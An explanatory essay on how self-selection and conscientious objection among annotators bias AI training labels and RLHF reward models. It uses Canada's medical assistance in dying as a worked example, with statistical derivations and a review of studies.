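# How conscientious objection and voluntary participation skew who supplies AI training judgments

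## What training judgments are and how objectors drop out

Many AI systems learn from recorded human judgments. People rate a chatbot's answers, mark posts as acceptable or unacceptable, or make decisions at work that somebody later collects. Training adjusts a model until its outputs resemble what those people chose. An annotator is anyone who supplies such judgments, including people who wouldn't describe their job that way. The annotator pool is everyone whose judgments enter a given training set. Developers rarely draw it at random from the target population, the people whose judgments they want the model to reflect.

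Voluntary participation often does little harm. Someone who turns down a week of marking bicycles in photographs presumably sees the same bicycles as the people who accept. It becomes a problem when the work belongs to a practice that part of the population thinks is wrong, such as explicit content, military work, abortion or assisted dying. Within the target population, objectors think the practice is wrong and accepters do not, so objectors have an additional reason to decline the work. If many of them do, accepters supply most of the judgments, and the model may reflect accepters' values as though everybody held them.

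### Three kinds of training data

Chat models learn partly from comparisons between replies. Suppose a user in Canada wants to talk to their doctor about medical assistance in dying (MAID), the Canadian legal term for a death in which a clinician administers or prescribes the drugs. The model drafts two replies. Reply A explains the eligibility rules and whom to call. Reply B does the same but opens with a paragraph on palliative care. An annotator reads both and picks the better one.

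Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to change a model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. Annotators rank alternative outputs. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model on the rankings, a second model that scores any possible answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons.

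Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, opens the account of reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives an annotator about a 73 percent chance of picking A. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

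The formula has a single r for everybody. A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explicitly states the assumption that all annotators have the same underlying preferences. A common refinement multiplies the score difference by a positive number specific to each annotator, larger for those whose choices follow the shared ordering more closely. This works for careless annotators, but not for an objector who carefully and consistently prefers reply B when the shared ordering favours A. A positive multiplier can shrink the gap between two scores but cannot reverse it, so the model treats the objector's disagreement as noise.

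RLHF is now one stage in what Lambert describes as a longer "post-training" sequence, which also includes instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In some pipelines a language model does the ranking, which costs much less than human feedback. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper on what survey research can teach AI developers, caution that a model used as a labeller has learned from human data and can show many of the same response biases as people. The leading companies also still use paid raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work the company obtains through data work platforms.

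Content moderation uses a simpler kind of data. A platform shows an annotator a post, such as a nude photograph with a caption, and the annotator marks it "allowed", "adults only" or "remove". Many thousands of these labels train a classifier, a model that sorts new posts into the same categories. Nobody compares two answers and there is no reward model, so the labels shape the classifier's behaviour fairly directly. As Eckman and colleagues note, people can legitimately disagree about whether a statement is toxic or offensive. If the people who take labelling jobs are less likely than others to call a text toxic, the classifier will also label less text as toxic.

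Clinical records are written by people who did not sign up to annotate data. Under the Canadian law of 2016, a physician or nurse practitioner assessing a MAID request had to check, among other things, that the patient was a mentally competent adult, had asked without outside pressure, and had a "grievous and irremediable" condition. If an assessor writes up these points and enters "eligible", a developer can use that word as a label and train a model to predict it from the rest of the file. The developer can instead use the whole write-up as a demonstration, an example of the desired behaviour that the model learns to imitate. Chat models also learn from demonstrations during instruction tuning.

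A comparison includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one, but a demonstration shows only what somebody did, so a clinician who would have declined the case contributes no counterexample. The number who do contribute can be very small. *I Am Okay With It* (Brown, Goodridge and colleagues, 2021) reports that Saskatchewan had more than 2,600 physicians and 267 nurse practitioners, of whom 35 took part in formal assessment or provision of medical assistance in dying (MAID) between November 2018 and February 2020.

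### Conscience and the other reasons for refusing

Not everyone outside that 35 counts as an objector. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans (2025), in *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, reviewed 58 ethics articles and proposed a general definition of conscientious objection as a health professional's refusal to participate in a legally authorised procedure because of deeply held personal beliefs. Most earlier definitions have the same three elements: a refusal to participate, a lawful service, and a reason of conscience. The first two apply easily to annotation, since labelling explicit images or rating answers about abortion is ordinarily lawful work.

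The third is harder because the literature does not agree on what counts as conscience. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans include religious belief, secular moral principle and emotional or psychological motives. So do Martins-Vale, Pereira and colleagues (2023) in *Conscientious Objection and Other Motivations for Refusal to Treat in Hastened Death*, a review of 12 studies. But in the Canadian research discussed in *What Is Right for Me, Is Not Necessarily Right for You*, a companion to the Saskatchewan paper, emotional reasons fall outside conscience, along with capacity and competence. The Canadian distinction seems more useful for training data, because a moderator who cannot bear to look at violent images may agree exactly with colleagues about which ones to permit. It therefore makes sense to reserve "conscientious objection" for refusals on moral or religious grounds and to treat distress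 as a separate reason.

The other reasons are mostly practical. Brown and colleagues interviewed 17 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners who did not take part in MAID. One was "okay with it" but would not risk a professional licence over it. Another described colleagues who could not afford the work, because four hours on a MAID case might bring in $100 while they still had to cover the clinic's overheads. Some did not know how to apply the eligibility criteria or the drug protocols. A 59-year-old clinician saw no point in starting so close to retirement. Others worked for faith-based employers that forbade MAID on their premises, and some of them resented the ban, so the records can also leave out people who accept MAID. Pay matters even to clinicians who provide MAID. In *Sustainability of medical assistance in dying provision*, a survey of Canadian providers, 47 percent did not feel well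 compensated and 32 percent would have given MAID more time for better pay.

A developer needs to tell these reasons apart because a refusal distorts the data only if its cause also affects how the person would judge. According to Eckman and colleagues, selection bias arises when a person's propensity to do the labelling correlates with their propensity to assign a particular label. Their example is a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in the bike lane, who is more likely than others to accept a job labelling photographs of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. Objectors' absence can bias the data in the same way, because the belief that keeps them away would also have changed some of their labels. If a clinician stays away because the fee is too low, the service is left short of staff, but there is no particular reason to think that the remaining assessors judge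 patients differently from the one who left.

In practice the reasons for refusing don't sort neatly, and some of the mundane ones may also skew the records. Someone who avoids MAID for fear of a lawsuit might well read the eligibility criteria more strictly than the people who do the assessments, and the records would then lack that legal caution too. As for conscientious refusals, Martins-Vale and colleagues stress that a professional can feel morally unable to carry out a procedure without being against the procedure itself. *Exploring perspectives of Scottish medical students* provides some evidence of this. In that study, 72.4 percent of respondents gave absolute support to legalising assisted dying but only 61.7 percent were definitely willing to take part, although another 14.9 percent were unsure whether they would object.

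People also misreport their reasons for refusing. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans cite research suggesting that some professionals invoke conscience to hide emotional or professional vulnerability, or to avoid the stigma of a controversial procedure. And an objector may do the work anyway, out of duty or because they need the money. So a refusal is weak evidence of how someone would have judged a case, and their stated reason is only somewhat better evidence.

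### Where people drop out

A decliner is anyone who is invited to supply judgments and does not, whatever the reason. Some decliners never refuse outright, and people can also leave the data after they start work. There are at least five points at which people drop out, and most have a counterpart in clinical work.

- Never applying. A person reads what the job involves and looks elsewhere. In medicine this can happen years earlier, when a student picks a specialty in which the contested procedure seldom comes up.
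- Failing a screen. Developers commonly give applicants a quiz, or plant items with known answers among the real ones. On a contested subject, an objector can fail by giving an honest answer that differs from the key.
- Refusing a consent form. A job with explicit or violent material may require workers to accept exposure to it in writing. The nearest clinical equivalent is the register of willing providers that some jurisdictions keep, which an objector can decline to join.
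- Skipping an item. The annotator stays in the job but passes over the cases they object to. In the Saskatchewan interviews, all 35 clinicians said that they would refer a patient who asked for MAID or direct them to somebody else, so the eligibility decision in the file would be another clinician's.
- Quitting. Eckman and colleagues point out that a survey ends when the questions run out, whereas labellers often carry on until they choose to stop. Somebody who gives up after 20 items is still in the pool, but with a hundredth of the influence of a colleague who does 2,000.

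Many labelling tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" button, so an annotator must either give a label or leave. Adding such a button may not lose much data. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the labellers had a "don't know" option and fewer than three percent chose it. But that result concerns uncertainty. Someone who thinks a task is morally wrong may know which label the instructions call for, and a "don't know" button gives them no way to record the objection.

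These exits differ from a developer's deliberate choice of annotators, though the two can look alike in the finished dataset. Coyne compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They compared applicants' rankings with their own, used 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff, and graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. In an early study of RLHF, Anthropic's researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model and did not filter them on agreement. They mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

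People can object to OpenAI's agreement filter because it is an explicit rule, and OpenAI stated whose preferences it wanted. Self-selection comes with no such statement because nobody decided on it. Anthropic's more open policy does not remove self-selection either. Dropping the agreement filter lets disagreement among hired workers into the data, but it cannot add the views of people who never took the job. Self-selection and screening can also combine, when most objectors don't apply and a screen then rejects some of the few who do.

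Suppose a developer trains a model on MAID assessments written by clinicians who accept MAID. The model has to learn how to check that a request is voluntary, that the patient has the capacity to make it and that the illness meets the legal test. Clinicians who do this work are the obvious source, and an objector who has never assessed a request might have little to add. But the same assessments also rest on the view that an assisted death is a proper outcome for an eligible patient, and nothing in the data separates that view from the skill. The model may therefore learn that the practice is acceptable as well as how to carry it out well.

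## How missing objectors change labels and models

The gap between a pool's judgments and the target population's depends on how strongly the decision to take part correlates with the judgments people would give. Survey statisticians derived this relationship for people who choose whether to answer a questionnaire, and it applies almost unchanged to annotation.

### The bias of a self-selected pool

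Give each member i of the target population two numbers. One is y_i, the judgment the person would give if asked, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". The other is c_i, the chance that the person takes part. Adding up all the c_i gives the expected size of the pool, and adding up c_i × y_i gives the expected number of "acceptable" judgments in it. In a pool of reasonable size, then,

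pool average ≈ sum of (c_i × y_i) / sum of c_i

Dividing top and bottom by the size of the population turns both sums into averages. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So the top becomes (average c × average y) + Cov(c, y). Dividing by average c and subtracting the population's true average leaves

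bias ≈ Cov(c, y) / average c

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives this formula for surveys that anyone can join. The bias is positive when people who are more likely to take part are also more likely to answer "acceptable".

Objection adds nothing to the covariance if objectors would have given the same labels as everyone else, as with the bicycles in photographs. It also adds nothing if objectors take part as readily as accepters, no matter how differently the two groups judge.

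There is decent evidence that moral outlook affects labels. The review *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Eckman and colleagues cite a finding that conservative labellers are less likely to flag anti-Black language. They also cite two studies in which models trained on different demographic groups' labels made different predictions. These studies grouped people by general outlook or background, so they don't measure how large the effect is for people who object to a particular practice.

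### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks people whether a chatbot's answer about MAID is acceptable. The figures below are invented, and the rest of the calculations use them.

| | Share of target population | Would rate the answer acceptable | Take part | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepters | 60% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Objectors | 40% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Accepters make up 60% of the population, and 70% of them would rate the answer acceptable. Objectors make up the other 40%, and 20% of them would. The rate for the whole population is therefore 50% (0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 20%). Of every 100 people, 54 accepters and 6 objectors take part, so objectors are only 10% of the pool. The pool's rate is 65% (0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 20%), which is 15 points too high.

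The formula gives the same result. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their population shares, the difference in participation and the difference in judgment: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.09. Dividing this by the average participation of 0.60 gives 0.15. If either difference were zero, the covariance would be zero.

This calculation assumes that participation is unrelated to judgment within each group, but the objectors who accept the work may well be the milder ones. If 40 percent of those who accept would rate the answer acceptable, compared with 20 percent of objectors as a whole, the pool's rate rises to 67 percent. Knowing who in the pool is an objector would not remove all of that error, because the objectors who take part differ from those who don't. Statisticians call this nonignorable nonresponse, which is selection bias that remains among people who are alike on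 every characteristic measured.

The bias depends only on the ratio of the two participation rates, so the same bias can arise in real annotator pools, which contain a tiny fraction of any target population. If 0.9 percent of accepters and 0.15 percent of objectors take part, instead of 90 and 15 percent, the pool is still 10 percent objectors and its rate is still 65 percent.

Lower participation rates can make the bias harder to see without reducing it. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews a version of the bias formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. The formula uses the "data defect correlation", the correlation across the population between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. At the original participation rates, that correlation is 0.37. At rates a hundred times lower, it is only about 0.02, but the error is still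 15 points.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't correct the error either. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, quotes Meng's summary of the problem: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The usual 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points either side of 65 with 100 annotators and about 1 point with 10,000, so the developer becomes much more confident in a figure that is just as wrong.

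Meng also proposed expressing the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally large typical error. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes a case where answers from 2.3 million potential US voters were no better for estimating Donald Trump's vote share than answers from about 400 people chosen at random. In the MAID example the effective sample size is 11, so truthful answers from a dozen people picked at random would be slightly more accurate, on average, than answers from a million self-selected annotators.

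Voluntary participation can also overrepresent objectors. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize decided by an open web poll with more than 90,000 voters. A new Bible translation that was not a nominee won with 72 percent of the vote after Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper campaigned for it. An annotation project open to anyone could similarly attract a far higher proportion of objectors than exists in the population.

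### Majority votes

Developers often ask three people to label each item and keep the majority label. Suppose they draw the three independently from the pool, and each has a 65 percent chance of saying "acceptable". The chance that at least two of them do so is

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

A panel drawn from the whole population would have returned "acceptable" half the time, so the vote has widened the error from 15 points to 22. Larger panels widen it further, returning "acceptable" about 76 percent of the time with five annotators and about 85 percent with eleven. Adding annotators can correct for careless labelling, but here it makes the pool's leaning more likely to prevail.

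A content moderation classifier can add a similar step. If it learns that a type of post has a 72 percent chance of the label "allowed", and the platform permits anything above 50 percent, the platform will permit every post of that type.

### From preferences to a chat model

The same percentages can describe preferences between the two replies from the earlier MAID conversation, where only reply B opens with palliative care. If 70 percent of accepters and 20 percent of objectors prefer A, the population splits evenly, but 65 percent of the recorded choices favour A.

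Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between the two scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

This is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, for the pool and ln(1), or zero, for the population. The reward model therefore scores A higher than the target population's preferences support.

Better training of the reward model would not remove the skew caused by missing objectors. Training applies a penalty for each recorded choice, and the penalty is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted share of choices for each response equals the recorded share. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the best-fitting reward is the true one if the Bradley–Terry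 formula holds and the comparisons follow their true distribution. A skewed pool supplies a different distribution, so the best-fitting reward reproduces that distribution instead.

The figure of 0.62 is based on the assumptions that the developer has plenty of comparisons, uses the individual choices, and has a reward model flexible enough to fit this pair exactly. Taking majority votes of three first would raise the lead to about 0.94. Real reward models score all answers with the same network, so training on this pair might also affect the scores of other answers, for instance by lowering the score of any reply that mentions palliative care.

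To stop the chat model from drifting too far during reinforcement learning, developers subtract from its reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximise average reward minus this penalty have a simple form:

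final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If the chat model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1, the final odds of A against B are e^(0.62 / 0.1), or roughly 490 to 1, so the model picks A about 99.8 percent of the time. If everyone in the target population had taken part, the reward lead would have been zero and the model would have kept choosing A 50 percent of the time.

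*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes this effect as raising each answer's share of preferences to the power 1/β. It puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example uses the end of that range where the effect is weakest. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model.

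Missing objectors can also reverse the measured preference. In another pair of replies, 60 percent of accepters and 15 percent of objectors prefer A, so the pool leans towards A while the population leans towards B. The last row of this table uses individual choices, not majority votes.

| | Even split, everyone | Even split, pool | Leaning to B, everyone | Leaning to B, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
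| Share preferring A | 50% | 65% | 42% | 55.5% |
| Majority of three prefers A | 50% | 72% | 38% | 58% |
| Reward lead of A | 0 | 0.62 | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| Final model picks A | 50% | 99.8% | 4% | 90% |

A complete pool would still have produced a model that gives A only 4 percent of the time, although 42 percent of people prefer it. RLHF itself causes that amplification, and absent objectors determine which side benefits from it. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues propose training methods that can make a model give answers in proportion to raters' preferences. On the evenly split pair, such a method would lower the model's rate from 99.8 percent to 65 percent, but the original 15-point error would remain.

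Slocum and colleagues point out that some amplification of the majority view can help when raters differ because of random mistakes, since it filters the mistakes out, much as a vote does. In the public preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and they cite work attributing much of this to noise. The argument does not apply to objectors, because they would give the same answer if asked again.

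The 99.8 percent figure is best read as a theoretical limit. It assumes that there are only two possible answers and that training reaches the optimum, though developers may stop early. Equal starting odds are also unusual. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the starting model often gave one response in the pair nearly all of the probability, perhaps because longer texts are much less probable. If the chat model initially favours B by 100 to 1, the same training raises A to about 83 percent, and at 1,000 to 1 to only about 33 percent. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models are often inaccurate, in which case β may partly correct their scores instead of exaggerating a true preference.

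### Why demonstrations lose more than ratings

In the ratings example, objectors still supply a tenth of the judgments, so a developer who can identify them could give their judgments more weight. This may not work for demonstrations, because the dataset may contain none of the responses objectors would give. For example, an objecting physician whose patient asks for MAID might refuse, refer the patient to a colleague, or propose a palliative consultation first. A dataset of completed MAID assessments contains none of these responses. Even if the physician does carry out the assessment, the form may offer only "eligible" and "ineligible", which leaves no way to record the response the physician would have preferred.

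Researchers who train systems on logs of past decisions call this problem deficient support. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines full support as past decision-makers having some chance of choosing every action the new system might choose, in every kind of case. With full support, weighting can correct the data. If clinicians in the data referred 5 percent of patients and the target population of clinicians would have referred 40 percent, each recorded referral can count eight times. Weighting cannot make this correction if the clinicians in the data never referred anyone, because there are no referrals to weight.

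A log has no information about how well an untried action would have worked, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the bias in the usual weighted estimate depends on the expected reward of those untried actions, so a developer cannot tell from the log how large that bias is. Pooling records from several hospitals may help, as long as at least one of them records referrals and refusals alongside assessments.

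A chat model's general training will have included text about referrals and refusals, so one-sided demonstrations are unlikely to erase these responses completely. But the demonstrations make them less probable, and later RLHF may not bring them back. The formula for the final model multiplies each answer's starting probability, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that in direct preference optimization, the reward implied by the model's probabilities is undefined for an answer with zero probability and unreliable for very rare answers.

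Suppose that after training on the demonstrations, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suggesting a palliative consultation first. With β at 0.1, the suggestion's reward must exceed the usual answer's by about 0.92 for the two to be equally likely, which corresponds to roughly 72 percent of raters preferring the suggestion. But in the standard procedure, raters compare answers the model has produced, so they would hardly ever see the suggestion and would have little chance to prefer it.

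### Clear-cut and contested items

The error varies a great deal from item to item. In the running example the pool has 30 percentage points fewer objectors than the population, so for any item

error = 0.30 × (accepters' rate − objectors' rate)

If an answer gave the wrong minimum age for MAID, perhaps 3 percent of accepters and 1 percent of objectors would approve it. The pool's approval rate would then be 2.8 percent instead of 2.2 percent, but a majority vote of three would reject the answer more than 99 percent of the time in either case. Voting therefore reduces the error from missing objectors on clear-cut items, although it increases that error on evenly split ones.

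Ambiguous items leave more room for a person's values to affect the decision. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, studied 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. That figure is partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguity from the pattern of annotations. The annotators' later review of their own labels is more informative. They were somewhat less likely to reject labels they had given to ambiguous items, so they seem to have stood by their readings even where other people read the item differently.

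An ambiguous item biases the labels only if accepters and objectors judge it differently, so an item that leaves both groups equally unsure produces no bias. The largest bias may come from an item that nobody finds ambiguous, because each group can be sure of a different answer. If objectors make up 30 percent of the people asked, and 95 percent of accepters but 5 percent of objectors would call an answer acceptable, labels from accepters alone overstate the share who find it acceptable by 27 points.

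Letting annotators skip items may worsen the labels on contested ones. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three annotators gave a main emotion label to only 184 of 1,677 items. The other two agreed with each other more strongly on those 184 than on the rest. The study could not separate the effects of having few labels and of which items the annotator chose, and it did not concern moral objection. Still, it shows why a project-wide headcount can mislead. If the objectors in the MAID pool label every easy item but skip half of the contested ones, their share of judgments on the contested items falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the pool's rate rises from 65 to about 67 percent.

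### Noise, disagreement and missing people

A developer who knows only that 65 percent of labels are "acceptable" cannot tell whether the other 35 percent are mistakes or considered disagreement, or whether other annotators would have split differently. Chew and colleagues address the first question with a framework in which a label reflects the population's shared reading of the item plus each annotator's own stable departure from it. Three kinds of error affect how reliably annotators express what they think: the difficulty of the item, lasting habits such as missing sarcasm, and passing conditions such as tiredness.

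When an objector judges something "unacceptable", that judgment reflects a stable difference from the shared reading. Such differences balance out across the whole target population, but not among annotators if most people on one side don't take part. The average label is then biased, even if every label accurately records what its annotator thinks.

Collecting more labels usually reduces noise, but only if the mistakes go in both directions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering on consistency alone therefore shifted ratings by nearly as much as the 15-point error in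 the MAID example, so a large shift after the annotator pool changes is weak evidence that objectors were missing.

Other influences can push accepters and objectors the same way, and recruiting more objectors would not correct them. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences raters' choices too much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could also shift their preferences systematically, and that the reward model would learn this shift even if every rater worked independently.

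To separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, Chew and colleagues used a dataset whose four annotators had returned after two months to judge their own and one another's labels and explanations. These verdicts should vary mostly between items if some items confuse everyone, but mostly between annotators and particular pairs of annotators if people hold different but stable views. The verdicts varied slightly more between judges than between items, and some pairs consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than others did. The researchers took this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation, but warned that a pair might also agree because they used the same shortcut or had the same training.

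This method can describe only the people in the dataset, and the researchers leave the representativeness of annotator pools to future work. Ordinary agreement statistics have the same limitation. In the MAID example, two people drawn at random from the target population would disagree 50 percent of the time, while two people drawn from the pool would disagree 45.5 percent of the time. The developer would see slightly higher agreement and might take it as a sign of good data.

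Where disagreement looks stable, Chew and colleagues suggest training on the full spread of labels instead of the majority's choice. That would keep the pool's 65–35 split from becoming more extreme, but the population's split is 50–50. Asking the same annotators again would help measure noise, and hiring more people through the same process would narrow the margin of error around 65 percent. The average would move only if the mix of people changed. If objectors made up 20 percent of the pool instead of 10, it would fall to 60 percent.

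## Deciding whose judgments the model should learn

The pool in the MAID example is 15 points too favourable only because the developer wanted to reflect a population in which 40 percent of people object. If the developer had instead wanted the judgments of people who accept MAID, the correct figure would be 70 percent, and the same pool, at 65 percent, would be 5 points too low. For a profession in which 20 percent object, the correct figure would be 60 percent (0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 20%), and the pool would be 5 points too high. So a developer has to choose a target population before anyone can measure or correct a skew.

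### Five possible target populations

Users are the obvious choice for a chat model because they receive its answers and the company can easily ask their opinion, but they select themselves too. People who dislike how a chatbot talks about assisted dying may stop using it, and the remaining users will then like its answers more than the full range of potential users would.

Some of the people a system affects never use it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions for developers to answer about their datasets, advises them to consider which communities a model will affect most, and which it could harm most if the annotator pool leaves them out. It cites research in which women who had experienced online abuse were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. Patients may similarly notice things about a MAID request that an assessor would miss. In *A Life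 Disrupted*, people with chronic illness wanted assessors to take the time to understand each applicant's suffering, decline over time and attempts at relief. But people also disagree about whom a contested practice affects. Opponents of abortion count the fetus, and some opponents of assisted dying count disabled people who might feel pressure to ask for it.

The general public has a good claim to supply the judgments when the question is what a society should tolerate, and a random sample would include objectors in proportion to their numbers. But most people have never seen a MAID assessment, and a majority can overlook harm to a minority. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course on survey methods, gives the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority may rate as safe.

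A developer could train a model on the judgments of practitioners who do the work, since they have the relevant skills and their records already exist. It could also draw on the whole profession, including members who refuse. Objection is often a view about the profession itself. In *Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians*, the most common reason for opposing legalisation, given by 81 percent, was that assisted dying breaches professional ethics. A developer who counts only the doctors who take part in effect sides with them in that dispute, perhaps without intending to.

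### The case for leaving objectors out

A developer building a tool for assessors of medical assistance in dying (MAID) could reasonably decide not to seek judgments from objectors. Parliament has permitted MAID for people who meet the criteria in Canada's *Criminal Code*, which compels nobody to provide it or help with it. If objectors also helped to define who is eligible, they could narrow a law they had failed to defeat, and patients who qualify under it could be refused.

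Training alone may not give an objector the understanding that assessors of assisted dying requests share, even though much of the work looks technical. For *Assessors' decision-making regarding applicant eligibility for Track 2 medical assistance in dying*, Pesut, Thorne and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 Canadian assessors and found that they shared an understanding of what counts as capacity and as a voluntary request. Díaz and colleagues describe a project that labelled Twitter images for signs of violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. Graduate students in social work were trained for the task, but their labels still differed significantly from those of people with ties to the community.

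The most serious worry is that objectors would answer a different question from the one asked. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* reports a 1997 survey of American forensic psychiatrists, in which those with ethical objections to assisted suicide favoured a higher threshold for competence and more extensive review. The difference remained after the researchers excluded respondents who thought it unethical for a psychiatrist to evaluate competence for this purpose. Competence is supposed to be a fact about the patient, but a psychiatrist who demands near-certain proof of it may be answering whether anyone should have access to assisted suicide. American courts have a similar worry about jurors, and exclude from death-penalty trials people whose opposition to the penalty would prevent them from following the law.

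The survey is old, and it covered standards in general, not particular patients. It also doesn't show which group's threshold was right. If objecting to a practice can raise a psychiatrist's threshold, accepting it can presumably lower one. A developer who discards objectors' labels as biased by their moral views needs some reason to think that accepters' labels aren't biased by theirs.

### Moral thresholds inside technical labels

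Under the Criminal Code, part of the MAID test depends on the patient's own judgment. The suffering must be "intolerable to them", and it must be impossible to relieve under conditions they consider acceptable. An assessor's own view of how much a person should bear is therefore the wrong label, whether or not the assessor accepts MAID. The assessor still has to judge whether the patient meets this criterion, as with the others. In *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7*, one assessor remembered an elderly client asking who had the right to determine the amount of their suffering.

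The other criteria leave more to the assessor's judgment. The patient must have an incurable condition, but Gupta and Downie (2025), in *Interpreting and operationalizing the incurability requirement in Canada's assisted dying legislation*, note that the term has no clear legal definition. The Government of Canada's *Advice to the Profession* explains "incurable" as meaning that no reasonable treatments remain, and leaves the clinician and patient to decide together which treatments are reasonable, given the patient's health, beliefs, values and goals. Decline is "advanced" when the loss of function is severe. Two clinicians who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a treatment is reasonable or a loss of function is severe.

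Assessors must also decide whether the patient's natural death is "reasonably foreseeable". If it is, the request goes through Track 1. If not, it goes through Track 2, where the assessment must normally last at least 90 days and involve somebody with expertise in the condition. Neither the 2016 law nor its 2021 revision defined the phrase, and Pesut (2025) explains in *Track 2 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)* that assessors had to interpret it themselves and build their practice around that interpretation. Pesut and colleagues found that their 23 assessors differed in how they applied the criterion and in which means of relieving suffering they considered reasonable. Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reports that interpretations of "reasonably foreseeable" ranged from six months to five years, in an article on what appears to be the same study.

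A case in the *MAiD Death Review Committee (MDRC) Report* (2025), from Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner, shows how this can affect a label. "Mrs. A", in her sixties, had obesity, diabetes, chronic pain and several related conditions, and was mostly housebound. Her assessors recorded that her conditions could improve with treatment and that rehabilitation might reverse some of her decline, but she turned down both. They found her condition incurable without that treatment, judged her death reasonably foreseeable and approved her under Track 1.

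Most members of the review committee agreed that her death was foreseeable. Those with MAID experience stressed that the wider "MAiD community of practice" would probably agree that she met the criterion. A few members disagreed and would have reserved Track 1 for people with weeks or months to live. A developer who trains a model on assessors' records would teach it the first interpretation and see no sign of the second.

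The report does not record which committee members object to MAID, so the split might reflect clinical experience rather than moral views. The stricter interpretation also has a legal problem, because under the Criminal Code a death can be foreseeable without a prognosis of a specific length of time. Still, members who appeal to a community of practice are relying on a convention that clinicians who take part in MAID have developed, largely without the colleagues who refuse.

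Some evidence points to pressures that could move that convention in one direction. Assessors told Pesut and colleagues that they worried about the risks of finding an applicant ineligible, and assessors in *Navigating medical assistance in dying* described guilt and sadness at having to find people ineligible. According to *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019*, most participating practitioners in New Zealand thought their country's criteria were too strict, though they also considered safeguards important. None of this proves that assessors apply the rules loosely, since a doctor can think a rule is too strict and still follow it exactly.

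Even judgments of capacity, on which the Canadian assessors agreed, can depend on an unstated threshold. *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* analysed evidence that experts gave to the Commission on Assisted Dying, a British inquiry. Some experts required proof of capacity before a patient could have access, while others would exclude patients only if they were found to lack it. In a borderline case, these two standards can produce opposite labels from the same interview.

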